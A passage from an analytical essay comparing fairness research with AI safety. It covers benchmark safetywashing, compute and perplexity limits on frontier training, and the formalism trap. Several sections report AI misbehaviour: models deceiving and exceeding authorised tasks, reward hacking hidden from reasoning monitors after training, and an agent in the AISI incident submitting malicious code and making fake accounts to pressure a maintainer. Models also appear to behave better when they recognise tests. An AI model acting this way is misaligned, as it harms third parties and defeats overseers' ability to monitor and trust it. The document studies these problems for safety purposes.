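| Robustness to distributional shift | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Critch scored fairness higher than two of the five problems from 2016, side effects and distributional shift. Critch gave distributional shift and preference learning the lowest scores because companies already wanted reliable products that understood their customers, so more research would mainly help them release powerful systems sooner. Side-effect research scored somewhat higher, but Critch thought it focused on mistakes in a system's work for its users and paid too little attention to harm to other people.

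The argument for fairness research concerned what Critch called governance demands, social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. "AI should be fair" is one such demand, and "AI should not lead to human extinction" is another. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary techniques are ten years away, but once researchers have published a partial solution, refusal is harder to defend and lawmakers can reasonably insist. Fairness research had produced partial solutions for one demand, and Critch thought its example would make AI governance in general more legitimate.

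Critch also hoped that fairness would make engineers think about society as a whole and notice the context in which people use their inventions. It might even make them object to concentrated power, since it is unfair to endanger all of humanity without giving everyone a say. Critch's recommended reading included Selbst and colleagues' critique and Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem, so Critch knew of the field's problems when recommending it.

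The neglect scores also suggest that the restatements of 2016 and 2021 did not displace older work, although one person's estimates are weak evidence. The score for agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, fell from 9 to 8, while the score for preference learning, which advertisers also wanted, fell from 5 to 1. The older work seems to have grown slowly while more marketable topics expanded.

### Objections to Critch

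Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, questioned the low scores for reliability and alignment. Critch assumed that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought a company would be more likely to weigh several qualities together. To use invented numbers, a company might rate reliability and speed out of 100 and release a product when the two scores add up to 150. Without new research, it might release a product that scores 75 on both. If research raises reliability to 90, it can release a slower but safer product with a speed of 60. Critch replied that reliability dominates such decisions in practice, but neither he nor Christiano offered data.

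Two other readers used the argument about governance to support alignment research. The commenter Nisan pointed out that better alignment techniques could legitimise a demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants. Rohin Shah expected most demands to take the form "make your system satisfy property P", where P is a vague term such as fairness. To comply, a company has to teach a model what P means and ensure that it still applies P in new situations, which requires research close to the two fields that Critch had rated lowest. These objections are persuasive. Many kinds of technical work can legitimise a demand, so this benefit can't by itself justify ranking fairness above alignment.

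The ranking depends more on where Critch expected disaster to come from. Critch worried more about many systems and institutions interacting in ways nobody controls than about a single system disobeying its user. Such interactions could lead to disaster even if each system does what its own user wants. Fairness concerns how one system treats many people, so it at least addresses conflicts of interest that alignment with a single user leaves out. Someone who considers a disobedient system the greater danger, as Shah did, will reverse the ranking.

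Daniel Filan objected that not every demand deserves legitimacy; established companies, for example, can shape regulations to keep out competitors. Critch replied that fairness was a useful demand because people fight less when things are fairer. He did not much mind that researchers had not settled on the best definition, since he cared mainly "that technical AI researchers are thinking about fairness at all".

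Critics of fairness research would reject that reply, since they object to what researchers think about once they adopt a formula. Later evidence for Critch's account is mixed. Examiners could expect US lenders to search for less discriminatory models partly because lenders had workable ways of finding them, which supports the account. New York's hiring law is a weaker fit, because its ratio came from a 1978 guideline and was feasible without new research.

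Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of techniques was holding governance back. Makers of such equipment must document each step of development, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same duties on AI companies without any advance in fairness or interpretability. In the lending programmes, examiners' visits had more effect than any particular metric, which also supports Holtman's view.

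### Making alignment the field's responsibility

In 2022 a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk publish, drew a social lesson from algorithmic fairness research. One commenter in *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, who had worked at a large technology company's AI laboratory, wrote that colleagues there treated any mention of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a faux pas, even over lunch. By the commenter's account, raising the subject distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and marked the speaker as someone who cared more about speculation than about people suffering now.

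The commenter concluded that most engineers learn their moral responsibilities from what people around them approve and disapprove of, so better arguments about AI risk would have little effect. Protests about hiring or pay had moved engineers because their community cared about those issues. The commenter therefore argued that the goal should be for machine-learning researchers to accept alignment as their responsibility, "as has happened with fairness".

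Other participants disputed both the diagnosis and the plan. One thought the arguments about AI risk were weak and seemed convincing within the community because people who already believed them had joined it. Another said that talk of AGI was no longer respectable in universities because earlier promises of intelligent machines had failed, much as people distrust predictions about nuclear fusion. One reader objected to the plan as an attempt to make alignment a culture-war issue, but withdrew the objection after the commenter explained.

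The most hostile reply argued that allying with diversity campaigns would displace concern about AI risk. It cited OpenAI's statement of risks for the image generator DALL·E 2, which discussed how the system drew flight attendants as women and builders as men. The reply objected that a reader might conclude such stereotypes were the greatest danger from AI. This reverses the accusation that safety crowds out fairness. One company's notes on an image generator are weak evidence for it, because stereotypes were among the harms this product could cause.

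The commenter was also unsure whether the plan would do more good than harm, and asked whether tripling the number of researchers who felt responsible for alignment would help if all the newcomers had different politics from LessWrong's. The history of fairness research suggests a different worry, that researchers who adopt a cause because their peers reward it will probably do the kind of work that earns the reward. The commenter said engineers use arguments mainly for "proving that your work counts as 'responsible AI'" by the current consensus, which is very close to the third step in the critics' account of absorption. Acceptance by the field brought jobs and a conference for fairness researchers, but Twitter and Microsoft still cut their ethics teams when money was short.

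### Fairness as a warning

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety and fair machine learning with a third field, human-in-the-loop autonomy, which studies machines such as self-driving cars that have to work around people. AI safety began with concern about extinction, fair machine learning with concern about inequity, and autonomy with concern about physical accidents. Each field then translated its concern into technical problems. Safety researchers forecast AI capabilities and studied how to match a machine's objective to human values. Fairness researchers compared error rates, and autonomy researchers tried to prove that a vehicle would stay within safe limits.

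Andrus and colleagues judged that all three fields were prone to the formalism trap. Much formal work on AI safety treats a person and a machine as players in a game and borrows assumptions from economics, such as perfectly rational agents. They argued that the validity of the resulting measures depends on the social context and on whether the public can influence the system. They also described how companies can exploit vague rules. For example, European data-protection law required consent without specifying it well, and large companies established their own versions before the law caught up.

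Fairness researchers had a conference where lawyers and social scientists could challenge them, and some openly discussed which technologies nobody should build, such as facial recognition for the police. AI safety had no independent conference in 2021, only workshops and panels at the large machine-learning meetings. If outside criticism keeps a field from relying too heavily on its own formulas, safety researchers had more reason for concern than fairness researchers did.

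But the evidence shows only that the fields were exposed to a risk. Andrus and colleagues reviewed the fields' histories and methods without identifying a safety measure that had already replaced the concern behind it. They also acknowledged that researchers in all three fields were beginning to question their own modelling choices, and both problem lists covered flawed proxies at length. That awareness may not be enough, because the lists' warnings are mostly about machines that exploit a bad measure, and a researcher who understands that problem can still choose a topic because it is easy to publish.

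As a remedy, they proposed changing how universities train researchers. Graduate students would work in clinics, as medical and law students do, consulting at length with real clients under professors' supervision. They would first ask whether a problem needed a technical solution, and only later which people and institutions a model should include. Such training could help students recognise a bad proxy in a hospital or a court. The client is less obvious for research on systems that do not exist yet.

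### Universities and safety by 2026

The resistance that the LessWrong commenter described has since weakened a great deal. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers a year to about 1,300, and overtook ethics. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate category. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and also finds growth, from about 600 safety papers at leading conferences in 2022 (9% of the total) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%).

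The content of these papers fits the critics' expectations better than Critch's hopes. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and that only 11% mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of harm later in a paper. The 11% figure also partly reflects the subject, since a paper on detecting deception in a model may have no present victims to describe. Few people are in a position to apply one field's lessons to the other. Roytburg and Miller found that collaboration between safety and ethics depended on a handful of authors, and that removing even a few of them from the data left the two fields much more separate.

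Student demand is a more direct sign of what universities do than conference papers are, because companies publish at the same conferences. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer in 2025 that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that "academia is not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

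Much of the research had moved to companies and non-profit organisations. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, which no computer science department could afford, and many researchers believed they needed a job in industry to work on the best models. Academic publishing was also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Some researchers therefore publish first on LessWrong or in online archives. This lets them avoid the conference reviewers whose preferences helped to shape fairness research. But academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they have little contact with academic conferences.

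## Safety benchmarks and numerical limits, 2023–2026

AI safety benchmarks multiplied along with the papers that used them. By 2024 researchers could score a language model for truthfulness, ethics, bias and resistance to attack. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, suspected that many of these scores would rise whenever a model became more capable, even if nobody had worked on its safety. They tested this in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, whether deliberately or by mistake.

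### How to test a safety benchmark

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on its results on 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on each safety benchmark.

This table applies the method to five invented models:

| Model | Maths test | Reading test | Capability score | Truthfulness benchmark | Jailbreak resistance |
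|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −1.9 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 45 | 50 | −0.9 | 48 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 55 | −0.2 | 45 | 80 |
| D | 75 | 70 | 0.9 | 66 | 55 |
| E | 90 | 85 | 2.1 | 78 | 50 |

To get the capability score, the analyst rescales each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then finds the weighted total that spreads the models out most, called the first principal component. When there are two tests and their scores rise together, each has a weight of 1/√2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.26 below in reading, so its capability score is −(1.41 + 1.26)/√2, or −1.9.

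The last step is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 24 and ρ is −0.2. A developer could expect to improve the truthfulness score just by training a more capable model, but would need some other way to improve the jailbreak score.

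### Which benchmarks followed capability

With the real models, the first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation in the capability tests. Ren and colleagues rescored the safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
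| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
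| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between capability tests was 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with capabilities is hard to distinguish from a capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Basart and Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, had helped create ETHICS, so the result counted against some of their earlier work.

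Small choices in a formula could decide which half a benchmark fell into. Calibration here means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts, where c is the model's confidence and a is how often it is right at that confidence:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure using only the first part had a correlation of 0.20.

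Benchmarks for bias did better on this test than benchmarks for alignment. Discrim-Eval and two others had low correlations with capability, so developers could not expect scale alone to improve scores on them. But as Ren and colleagues stressed, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures discrimination well. The estimates are also imprecise, since with 26 models a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The uncertainty is larger still because several of the models came from the same families.

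Developers can use a benchmark in ways its creators did not intend, as happened with the bias test BBQ. Its questions are designed to elicit stereotyped answers and come in two versions, one with an ambiguous context and one whose context gives the answer. The second version mainly tests reading comprehension, and its scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ's creators included it as a contrast to the ambiguous version, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues describe a similar drift in image recognition research, where early measures of robustness corrected for a model's general accuracy and later papers dropped the correction. Toolkit makers had similarly kept the number from the four-fifths rule and discarded the agencies' caveats.

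### What a high correlation means

Scores on a safety benchmark can rise with capability for two reasons. The benchmark may measure the wrong thing, as when "truthfulness" turns out to mean getting answers right, or more capable models may really be safer in the respect it measures. For example, an agent that understands a complicated rule is less likely to break it by accident. Ren and colleagues accept this second possibility and advise safety researchers to leave such problems to the ordinary progress of the technology. That advice is reasonable if the relationship continues to hold, but if it breaks down in very capable models, the field will have neglected the problem because of data from weak ones.

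Comparing models of different ages is also a problem, because newer models usually receive both more computing power and more safety training. A safety score could therefore correlate with capability even if safety training caused the whole improvement. The paper partly addresses this by repeating the analysis on base models, which have been through pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, but not safety training. Among base models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, and MT-Bench scores 0.64. Safety training can't explain those figures, although it may explain some of the difference between chat models.

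Data from December 2026 bear on the same objection in a different way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote about how the industry might limit its own speed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives misalignment scores for four Claude models that entered the later stages of training together. In the automated audit, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the most capable, Fable 5.2, at 2.67.

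The four models went through the later training at the same time, so a difference in age can't explain the trend. Kaplan takes the trend as preliminary evidence that stronger base models learn more from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. Four models are also weak evidence, since a random order would line up this neatly once in 24 times.

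Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing arises in three ways: people assume that work by a safety team is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary capability research as safety research to win grants. All three are plausible, but the paper doesn't count cases of any of them. Its correlations show that half the benchmarks would let someone pass off capability as safety, and the BBQ example shows that at least one company used such a benchmark, but neither shows how much of the field's work has been wasted.

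### Does research go where measurement is easy?

Ren and colleagues had to leave out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden "trojan" behaviours because these subjects had no well-established benchmarks. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers use automated metrics also suggests that researchers favour problems they can measure. Neither fact shows that researchers left harder questions for easier ones, since few may have worked on the harder questions in the first place. Two studies from August 2026 show why the preference for measurable problems could grow.

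In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The team gave the agents ten failures in small open models that it could already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A score makes this kind of work possible because an agent can test one method after another without waiting for a person's opinion.

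Deciding what to work on has no such score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human judges. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance.

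If people with relevant knowledge disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, the labels are an uncertain guide to which research is worth doing. An expert's preference for a proposal is also a proxy for how much the research would reduce danger, which nobody will know for years.

The two results suggest that AI agents will make measurable safety research require much less human effort, while people will still have to judge everything else. A laboratory that wants visible progress could then get far more of it from measurable research. This is an inference about incentives, and the studies don't show that any laboratory has moved people away from research that depends on human judgment. Agents could also take over the routine work of reducing known failures, which would give experienced researchers more time for problems that nobody can yet measure.

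The evidence of narrowing is clearer in interpretability research. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team would shift from seeking a full explanation of neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already based monitors for its working systems on such tools.

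A team was giving less attention to a broad question it had pursued. This looks like the fourth step in the critics' account of absorption, in which work on whatever the measure leaves out dwindles. But Lindsey's reasons don't fit the third step, because the team had found the question hard and no reviewer or benchmark was rewarding the team for giving up.

The decision is also easy to defend. If very capable systems arrive within a few years, a complete theory that takes ten will come too late. A monitor that catches some misbehaviour now is worth having even if nobody fully understands why it works, and using it on real systems will reveal faults that a laboratory study might miss. The team doesn't claim to have solved the problem either, since it considers the tools too unreliable to be a primary defence. The drawback is that research that can't produce anything useful in 18 months is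 left out. A company can reasonably leave that research to universities and public funders, provided that somebody there takes it up.

### Compute thresholds in law

More capable models tend to score higher on safety benchmarks. Several laws rest on nearly the opposite assumption, that more capable models are more dangerous, and use training compute as a proxy for both capability and danger.

The unit is a single arithmetic operation. A common estimate, which Ren and colleagues also use, is:

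training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, about twice that amount, and attach safety duties to models above it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. Like the four-fifths rule in its original form, these thresholds help regulators decide where to look but don't establish wrongdoing.

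Legislators had good reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. It also followed capability closely at the time. Among the base models Ren and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between training compute and the capability score was 0.97.

But the connection depended on how companies were improving their models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries assumed that larger pretraining runs were the route to stronger systems, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer, 机器之心 reports.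 Some of these models set new records for capability.

Kaplan explained that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs had. A developer might even stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run passing 10²⁶, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments and generating data. The laws' definition of a frontier model could therefore miss models that are at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

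Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. This would bring more of its own models under the rules, so the request seems unlikely to be an attempt to shape the measure to suit its products. But a lower threshold is only a temporary fix. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by three quarters every year, a threshold ten times lower would be out of date again after about twenty months.

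### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that companies should therefore compare models by how well they predict text instead of by compute. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that comes next.

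Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.25. It then gives "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

(1.39 + 0.22 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.77

The perplexity is e raised to this power, or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely words.

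OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The log-perplexity was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model still unreleased in November 2026. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token thus rose from 40% to 47% and then 48%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the independent evaluator METR that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since.

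Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be. If the recent trend held, OpenAI's unreleased models would reach 0.70 in two or three months. Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

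A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a company that had just published data useful to its competitors, but Pachocki had not given a number at which anyone would have to stop.

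Any particular numerical limit would be hard to justify. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but its connection to danger would be a guess, and one based on a narrow sample, because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of code.

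Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of prediction itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 nine times out of ten, and 0.001 the tenth time. Another gives it 0.6 eight times and 0.3 twice. If each model's top choice is correct only in the cases with 0.6, the first model is right nine times and the second eight. Yet the first has a worse log-perplexity, 1.15 compared with 0.65, because its one confident mistake adds so much to the average.

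Results are also hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total of 100 on the logarithmic scale, a company that divides it into 125 tokens reports 0.80 per token and one that divides it into 160 reports 0.63. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a simple common limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy, which is true if all the companies score the same text and divide by its length in characters.

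### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit on its own. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

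| Model | Log-perplexity (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This mismatch between loss and capability is the best-supported of Kaplan's objections, and independent readers of OpenAI's graph noticed it too. Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart.

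Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A company facing this limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which would raise the loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. To lower its score on a broad capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie to evaluators. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily game it if it tried.

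The third objection concerns safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to pursue a score instead of the intended goal. Faulty environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents. Kaplan also argues that stronger pretraining helps, citing the misalignment scores of the four Claude models as evidence.

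Kaplan acknowledges evidence against this third objection as well. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. That may be so, but the data from four models don't settle whether monitors will improve faster than models' ability to work without written reasoning. The first two objections are enough to rule out loss as the only limit. Loss can still serve as an early warning, as Kaplan recommends, because a company can measure it before the riskier stage of training begins.

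Kaplan would add measurements of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives related figures on how much research AI agents do, how well people oversee them and how the company divides its compute. Several measurements are harder to game than one, but a company could still choose which to emphasise when they conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own staff. In US lending, examiners with that kind of access did more to keep testing going than any particular ratio.

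*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their compute, regardless of what the resulting models can do. In its example, a company that now uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research would cut this to 20% and use more compute to serve customers. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, prefers this kind of rule because a limit on finished models lets companies keep accumulating better algorithms to use when the limit ends. But someone would have to decide which projects count as capabilities research, and Ren and colleagues found that even safety researchers couldn't reliably tell by argument which of their benchmarks measured capability.

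None of these limits was in force by early December 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to focus on security and alignment, although no agreed numerical limit required the delay.

### A model that failed its tests

Alignment tests led OpenAI to shelve a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. The company had planned to release it in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in the tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

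OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market because of behaviour that safety researchers had worried about for years. This is good evidence that safety measures can change companies' decisions. Without a test, employees with doubts about the model would have had only their impressions to support a case against launching it. New York's hiring audits had no comparable power to stop a tool.

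The decision remained OpenAI's, however, because the company set the standard, ran the tests and could have changed either. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, so the shelved model may not be the only one. But a company under more financial pressure might choose differently, as several did when they cut their ethics teams in 2022 and 2023.

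OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its release is harder to interpret than the earlier failure. A model that deceives people during a test shows that it can deceive them, but one that passes may be more honest or may have recognised the test.

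## Where AI safety differs from fairness

A pretrial risk score such as COMPAS gives the same result whether or not an auditor is watching, but GPT-6.2 Astra may have passed OpenAI's tests because it recognised them as tests. AI safety also differs from fairness in what evidence is available, how much of the danger lies inside the model, how much people agree on the goal, and who supports the work. Any of these differences could make the formalism trap more or less dangerous for safety researchers.

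### When a model reacts to the test

A language model might behave differently because it is being tested, which the software tested for fairness did not do. Training a model against a measure can also change the model in ways that make the measure less accurate. People and companies did react to fairness measures. Defendants had a reason to lie on the COMPAS questionnaire, and some New York employers apparently kept bad audit results private.

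In October 2026 Google described how training had made one such measure less reliable, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

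Suppose those features track the number of hacks and the model began with 100. About 89 were mentioned in its reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there were 126 hacks, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. The number of unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled, but someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. It was a small run and not part of any product, so the effect in a commercial model could be larger or smaller. Training penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so the model produced less of it, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

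Fairness metrics don't usually fail like this. When Pymetrics adjusted its models to meet the four-fifths standard, the selection rates in its data became more equal, even if the standard left out other things. Google's penalty, by contrast, made the measure itself less accurate. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers therefore have to leave one of their most useful measures out of training to keep it accurate.

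Evidence that models behave differently during tests is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off some safety filters to see what the agents could do. The technical report, quoted on a software developer's weblog (Willison, 2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. In one attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

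The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario with changes, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often and wrote more often that they were being tested.

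The newer models may be safer, or better at recognising tests, or both. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it would misbehave in a share *m* of real tasks and recognises a share *q* of tests, then:

measured rate = m × (1 − q)

In an invented example, an older model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but it recognises 20% of tests and behaves well in those, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. A newer model would misbehave in 20% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, so its measured rate is 4%. The newer model appears twice as safe although it is twice as likely to misbehave in use. The institute's findings show why a falling attack rate can't settle whether newer models are safer, though they don't show that newer models are worse.

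Experimental evidence also indicates that familiarity with tests can inflate safety scores. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a study in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Researchers can partly correct for this by excluding runs in which a model writes that it is being tested. But this works only while models write such remarks, and a training penalty could remove them, as Google's penalty removed mentions of hacking. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

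Safety researchers do have one great advantage, which is that the institute could replay the same situation many times and change a single detail. Nobody can do that with a judge. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity without relying on what the model writes, though Anthropic does not yet trust such tools as a primary defence. Even so, the formalism trap is more dangerous for safety, because a safety score can be wrong even about what it measures and may become less reliable as models improve, whereas a fairness metric can leave out most of what matters and still be accurate about what it measures.

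### Learning from lesser incidents

Unfair decisions recur, so people can count them. ProPublica, for example, compared thousands of defendants' COMPAS risk scores with whether they were later charged with new crimes. If an AI system permanently took control from people, nobody could study a second case or correct the test that had failed to predict the first.

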